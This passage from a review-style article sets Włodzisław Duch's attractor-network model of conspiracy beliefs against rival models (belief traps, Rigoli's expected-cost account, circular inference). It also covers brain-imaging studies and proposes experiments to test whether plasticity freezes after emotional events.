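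The model is less able to explain why the altered claims last longer, because if many people had the same strong attractor, their versions should become more alike. Cheng and colleagues suggest that new versions renew the attention of a tired audience, and that old rumours return when someone adds current details. Both explanations need an audience, which Duch's model lacks. His wide basins could still contribute, because a believer with such a basin would recognize the same plot in many wordings. Each new version could then reach existing believers and still look like news to everyone else.

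## Reception and rival models, 2021 to 2026

Most press coverage of Duch's paper repeated his university's account. The science news site Technology Networks reprinted Kopczyńska's article under a new title, and the Social Science Research Council's *How Memes and Network Models Can Help Us Understand Conspiracy Theories* consists of the first two paragraphs of that reprint, without comment. On 2 October 2021 Neuroscience News reported that researchers had "found" that memes act as attractor states in the brain. Duch, the paper's only author, had proposed this without measuring any brains. Research in Poland wrote its own article but quoted only Duch.

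Like Duch's paper, three later publications offer formal models of stubborn or conspiratorial beliefs, but none cites him: Scheffer, Borsboom and colleagues (2022), in *Belief traps*; Francesco Rigoli's *Deconstructing the Conspiratorial Mind*; and Leclercq, Szaffarczyk and colleagues (2024), in *Conspiracy beliefs and perceptual inference in times of political uncertainty*. Scheffer and colleagues submitted their article only five months after Duch's came out, so they may have missed it, although the preprint was then over six years old. Leclercq and colleagues had more time, and they discuss earlier models of conspiracy belief. They cite Rigoli's as an example of a purely theoretical model, a description that also fits Duch's.

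Two of the three models nevertheless use attractors, which both groups took from older work. Tschofenig and colleagues also note that associative reasoning and semantic priming, in which one concept makes related ones easier to recall, can be used to describe changes of belief, and they credit a 2024 paper by Olsson and Galesic. These researchers therefore share Duch's general approach, but they do not seem to have taken it from him. He had named more complex simulations as the next step, but according to Research in Poland, his recent work is on phonetic hearing and its effect on language teaching, especially for infants.

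### Belief traps

Scheffer and colleagues explain stubborn beliefs by confirmation bias. The more evidence people perceive for a belief, the more firmly they hold it, and the more firmly they hold it, the more favourable the evidence looks to them. The researchers present this as a graph, but a simple pair of equations, which is not theirs, behaves in the same way:

B = tanh(kP), P = E + cB

B is the strength of the belief, from −1 (complete disbelief) to +1 (complete belief). E is the objective evidence, and P is the evidence as the person perceives it. The number c measures confirmation bias. The number k measures black-and-white thinking, because a large k turns even slight evidence into near certainty. When kc is below 1, belief follows the evidence smoothly. When kc is above 1, belief and disbelief are both stable over a range of evidence, and which one a person holds depends on their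 history.

With k = 2 and c = 1, a believer has a B of 0.96 when the evidence is neutral. As evidence against the belief accumulates, B falls slowly to 0.71 at E = −0.27. Slightly more contrary evidence then drops B to −0.99. Removing that last piece of evidence will not restore the belief, because E would first have to rise to +0.27.

RFHN does not predict such a collapse, because frozen memories change only in small steps. The 20% average fall in the chatbot experiment fits either account, since it could reflect small changes in most people or a few people giving up the belief entirely while most hardly moved. The distribution of individual changes would be better evidence for telling the two apart.

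The two accounts also disagree about stress. Scheffer and colleagues cite evidence that stress promotes black-and-white thinking, and in the equations, raising k from 1.5 to 2 almost doubles the contrary evidence that a belief can withstand, from 0.14 to 0.27. A frightened believer should therefore be especially hard to persuade. In RFHN, fear makes the brain more plastic, so the same person should be unusually easy to persuade until the freeze. Both could be right if people become easier to persuade during short arousal but harder to persuade under long stress, but the two accounts still make different predictions for the first few days after a disaster.

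Resistance to evidence may not require a fall in plasticity. In experiments that Scheffer and colleagues describe, participants judged the average of a sequence of numbers and then saw more numbers. They gave less weight to the later numbers, especially those that contradicted their first judgement. This happened within a single task, probably because brain activity had already settled into an attractor, where new input has less influence. Scheffer and colleagues think that lasting beliefs also involve changes in the connections between neurons, and that removing them therefore takes repeated exposure to contrary evidence.

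They also mention phobia treatments based on a different view of recall, in which reactivating a fear memory may make it changeable for a short time before the brain stabilizes it again. If conspiracy beliefs behave like this, the freeze in RFHN is reversible, and each recall could correct the memory or strengthen it.

Scheffer and colleagues recommend better education and less social stress, and suggest that a universal basic income might go "a surprisingly long way". They did not fit their graph to data, so it does not establish this. It does give a reason to expect that improving people's circumstances could weaken beliefs they already hold. In RFHN, by contrast, the brain has already fixed the beliefs by the time calm returns, so calm does not undo them.

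### The costliest theory to reject

Rigoli assumes that the brain compares a conspiracy theory with an ordinary explanation using prior beliefs, new evidence and the expected consequences of accepting each. The brain then accepts the one with the better expected consequences, and the person sincerely believes it. Rigoli's model has no network or attractors.

His main example is the rumour that COVID-19 vaccines are a plot to reduce fertility. Suppose a young woman who badly wants children gives the rumour a 20% chance of being true. Suppose also, for illustration, that she would lose 100 units by getting vaccinated if the rumour were true, and 10 by refusing the vaccine if it were safe. Accepting the rumour has an expected loss of 0.8 × 10 = 8, and rejecting it has an expected loss of 0.2 × 100 = 20, so she accepts it, as she would at any probability above about 9%. An older woman with no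 plans for children and more to fear from the virus could see the same evidence and reject the rumour.

This differs from ordinary wishful thinking, because the young woman would much prefer the vaccine to be safe. Rigoli predicts that people are biased towards the theory they would lose most by rejecting, even when it is the less pleasant one. He also expects people to accept theories that bring them gains. Philip IV of France accused the Templars of plotting against Christianity and then confiscated their property, though he could have profited from the accusation without believing it. Rigoli acknowledges that nobody had yet tested the prediction about gains.

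RFHN makes neither prediction, since two people with the same plasticity and the same experiences should form the same memories whatever they stand to gain or lose. The accounts also differ when the stakes change. If the young woman later decides against having children, Rigoli's model implies that the rumour should lose some of its appeal, while RFHN implies that its appeal should stay the same.

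A weakness of Rigoli's model is the step from acting on a theory to believing it, since someone can avoid a vaccine as a precaution while thinking the rumour is probably false. Rigoli also leaves open where prior beliefs come from, and says the model would need extending to capture people who stay fixed on a theory after experience contradicts it. Although the two models explain different things, Duch's could help with both gaps by supplying distorted priors that are slow to change.

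Rigoli also says more about the content of the beliefs. He argues that bad and surprising events encourage unfounded conspiracy theories when the usual explanations are themselves unrealistic. For example, people who had heard that globalization enriches everyone struggled to explain the 2008 economic crisis, and blaming a clique of financiers fitted their experience better. On this view, residents of the factory town would be less likely to suspect a plot if the first official explanation were believable.

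### Circular inference

Leclercq and colleagues came closest to testing a sequence like the one in RFHN. They recruited 623 people, who took part a month before and a month after a divisive political event in their country. The events were the 2020 US presidential election (212 participants), the implementation of Brexit in the UK in 2021 (225) and the 2022 French presidential election (186). Participants rated their distress about the event and completed a 15-item questionnaire on conspiracy beliefs.

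They also looked at a Necker cube, a line drawing of a cube that a viewer can see either from above or from below. It appeared 640 times per session, with gaps of 0.1 to 1.2 seconds, and participants reported each time which way they saw it. The researchers fitted a model called circular inference to the answers. In this model, signals go round in loops in the brain, so that it counts an existing belief again as if it were fresh evidence. For a viewer with no preference for either view, the equation simplifies to:

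dL/dt = aL − r sinh(L) + wS

L is the logarithm of the odds that the cube is seen from above, so L = 0 means complete uncertainty. The first term amplifies the viewer's current belief. The second pulls the belief back towards uncertainty, because the scene may have changed since the viewer last looked. The third adds the sensory input S with weight w. If a is smaller than r, the belief fades while the cube is off the screen, and if a is larger, there are two attractors.

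The average fitted value of a/r was about 1.85. At that value, L settles near +2.04 or −2.04, which corresponds to 88% confidence in one view of a drawing that supports both equally. The model thus produces a confident, stable belief through feedback, without learning or a change in plasticity.

Before the events, participants with higher conspiracy scores gave slightly more weight to sensory input (correlation 0.098). A month after the events, average distress had fallen and the average conspiracy score had risen from 33.8 to 34.7. The 330 people whose distress fell had an average rise of 1.3 points in their conspiracy scores and came to rely more on their existing beliefs when viewing the cube. Among those whose distress rose, conspiracy scores and reliance on existing beliefs both fell slightly. Leclercq and colleagues conclude that people first search their surroundings for an explanation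 and later defend the one they have found.

That resembles Duch's account of an open phase followed by a rigid one, and the link between rigidity and relief fits his idea that an explanation ends learning. But the evidence is thin. The difference in conspiracy scores between the two groups was only just significant on a one-sided test. Among people whose distress fell, changes in belief and in reliance on prior beliefs correlated at 0.116, so one accounts for about 1% of the variation in the other. Leclercq and colleagues acknowledge that the effects are small and that some do not appear in each country separately.

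The sample as a whole also showed no general freeze. Average reliance on prior beliefs hardly changed, and perception of the cube became slightly less stable after the events. Everyone knew the election dates in advance, and two sessions two months apart cannot capture a change in the brain that might take hours or days. The study measured how people weigh information, not how quickly they learn. Its distinctive prediction is that people whose conspiracy beliefs harden will also become more rigid in how they see a meaningless drawing. RFHN does not require this, because it places the distortion in particular memories.

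### Brain imaging

Imaging studies have so far looked at people who already hold their beliefs. *People who believe in conspiracy theories process information differently* (Dolan, 2025) describes a study in *Scientific Reports* by Shuguang Zhao, Ting Wang and Bingsen Xiong. They surveyed 388 Chinese speakers, invited those who scored in the top and bottom tenth for conspiracy belief, and scanned 19 high scorers and 12 low scorers. In the scanner, participants rated 72 statements that looked like posts on Weibo, a Chinese social media platform, half of them conspiracy theories and half factual statements from state media.

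The two groups rated the factual statements about equally and showed no significant difference in brain activity while judging them. When judging conspiracy theories, high scorers had more activity in the ventromedial and dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, which researchers associate with value and uncertainty. Low scorers had more activity in the hippocampus and the precuneus, which play a part in memory.

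Another study, *The truth is in there*, gives partial support. Its 30 participants judged statements about facts, politics, religion, superstition and conspiracy theories. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex dropped further when participants disbelieved a statement than when they believed it. Disbelief in conspiracy theories specifically was associated with activity in the parahippocampal gyrus, next to the hippocampus, and the retrosplenial cortex. In both studies, rejecting a conspiracy theory seems to involve memory regions more than accepting one does.

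This result does not clearly contradict the theory that believers match new events to distorted memories, though it may appear to. The hippocampus is only one part of the memory system, and more activity there does not show what a person is remembering. A low scorer might be searching for facts that contradict the post, while a believer with a strong attractor might need to search very little. One group had only 12 people, so the result also needs repeating before anyone relies heavily on it.

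*Neural Mechanisms of Cognitive Conflict* reports brain scans of 39 people who accepted COVID-19 vaccination, taken while they judged true and false statements about vaccines. The researchers expected false statements to activate emotional regions such as the amygdala, but found no significant evidence of this. The result does not count against RFHN, because Duch's model requires strong emotion when the memory forms, which may be years before the scan.

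None of these studies provides evidence about plasticity. The scanner records changes in blood flow over seconds, and a single session cannot show whether connections changed quickly in the past and then stopped changing. To find out, researchers would have to follow the same people from before they adopted a belief until after it had settled.

### Whether anyone could test the freeze

The imaging studies support Duch's view that current techniques can hardly detect the changes he describes. His ethical objection to experiments on people is less convincing, because psychologists have found ways to study conspiracy beliefs without planting real ones.

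In the experiment in *The role of interdependent self‐construal in mitigating the effect of conspiratorial beliefs*, participants imagined reading an online article about an invented disease called Dyspeptmeria. One version described the scientific evidence about its origin as robust. In the other, people in some online discussions suspected a cover-up, and many people thought the media were exaggerating. Using an invented disease meant that participants could not leave with a false belief about a real one. However, an imagined article is unlikely to frighten anyone very much, and RFHN concerns what happens under strong emotion.

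In *The Psychology of Conspiracy Theories and Societal Challenges*, Qi Zhao analysed data on 47,816 people in 67 countries and found that conspiracy beliefs were more common where the risk of natural disasters was higher and the capacity to cope with them was lower. This finding concerns lasting danger, so it fits the stress explanation of Scheffer and colleagues at least as well as RFHN, which concerns single emotional events and their aftermath.

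A closer test would compare people who accepted a theory within days of a shocking event with people who accepted the same theory months later. If RFHN is right, the early believers should resist correction more and blame the same culprits for more unrelated events. Dated social media posts could show when each person first endorsed the theory, and they are more reliable than asking people afterwards. But people who already distrust the authorities will probably be among the first to suspect a plot, and they would be harder to correct anyway. Researchers would therefore need measurements of distrust from before the event, which would exist only if a suitable survey was already running.

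Random assignment would avoid this problem. After an industrial accident, researchers could send everyone in a study the same accurate report, randomly choosing who receives it on the second day and who receives it six weeks later. RFHN predicts a large advantage for the early report, but that would also be expected from the well-known tendency of first impressions to influence later ones. Comparing people who already suspect a plot on the second day would be more informative. If Duch is right, the most upset of them should change their minds most, whereas Scheffer and colleagues' account implies that they should change their minds least.

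It would also help to know whether the freeze affects learning in general. *Associative Learning in a Conspiratorial Frame* (2025) applies an effect called blocking to conspiracy theories. Once people have learned that one cue predicts an outcome, they learn little about a second cue that appears alongside it, because the outcome no longer surprises them. In the standard model of blocking, each trial closes a fixed share of the gap between what a person expects and what happens. If that share is one half, five trials with the first cue raise the expectation from 0 to 0.97 out of 1. A second cue then gains only 0.016 on its first trial, compared with 0.5 if the person had learned nothing beforehand. Likewise, someone who meets a conspiratorial explanation first should learn less about the alternatives.

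Blocking makes the first explanation hard to replace without changing the learning rate, so it should hinder learning only about other explanations of the same event. A general drop in plasticity should also slow learning on an unrelated task, such as finding out which of two symbols more often earns a small reward. Researchers could give people that task repeatedly in the weeks after an accident, without deception or a scanner. If people who had adopted a conspiracy theory learned the symbols as quickly as everyone else, Duch would have to explain how plasticity could fall for some memories and not for others.
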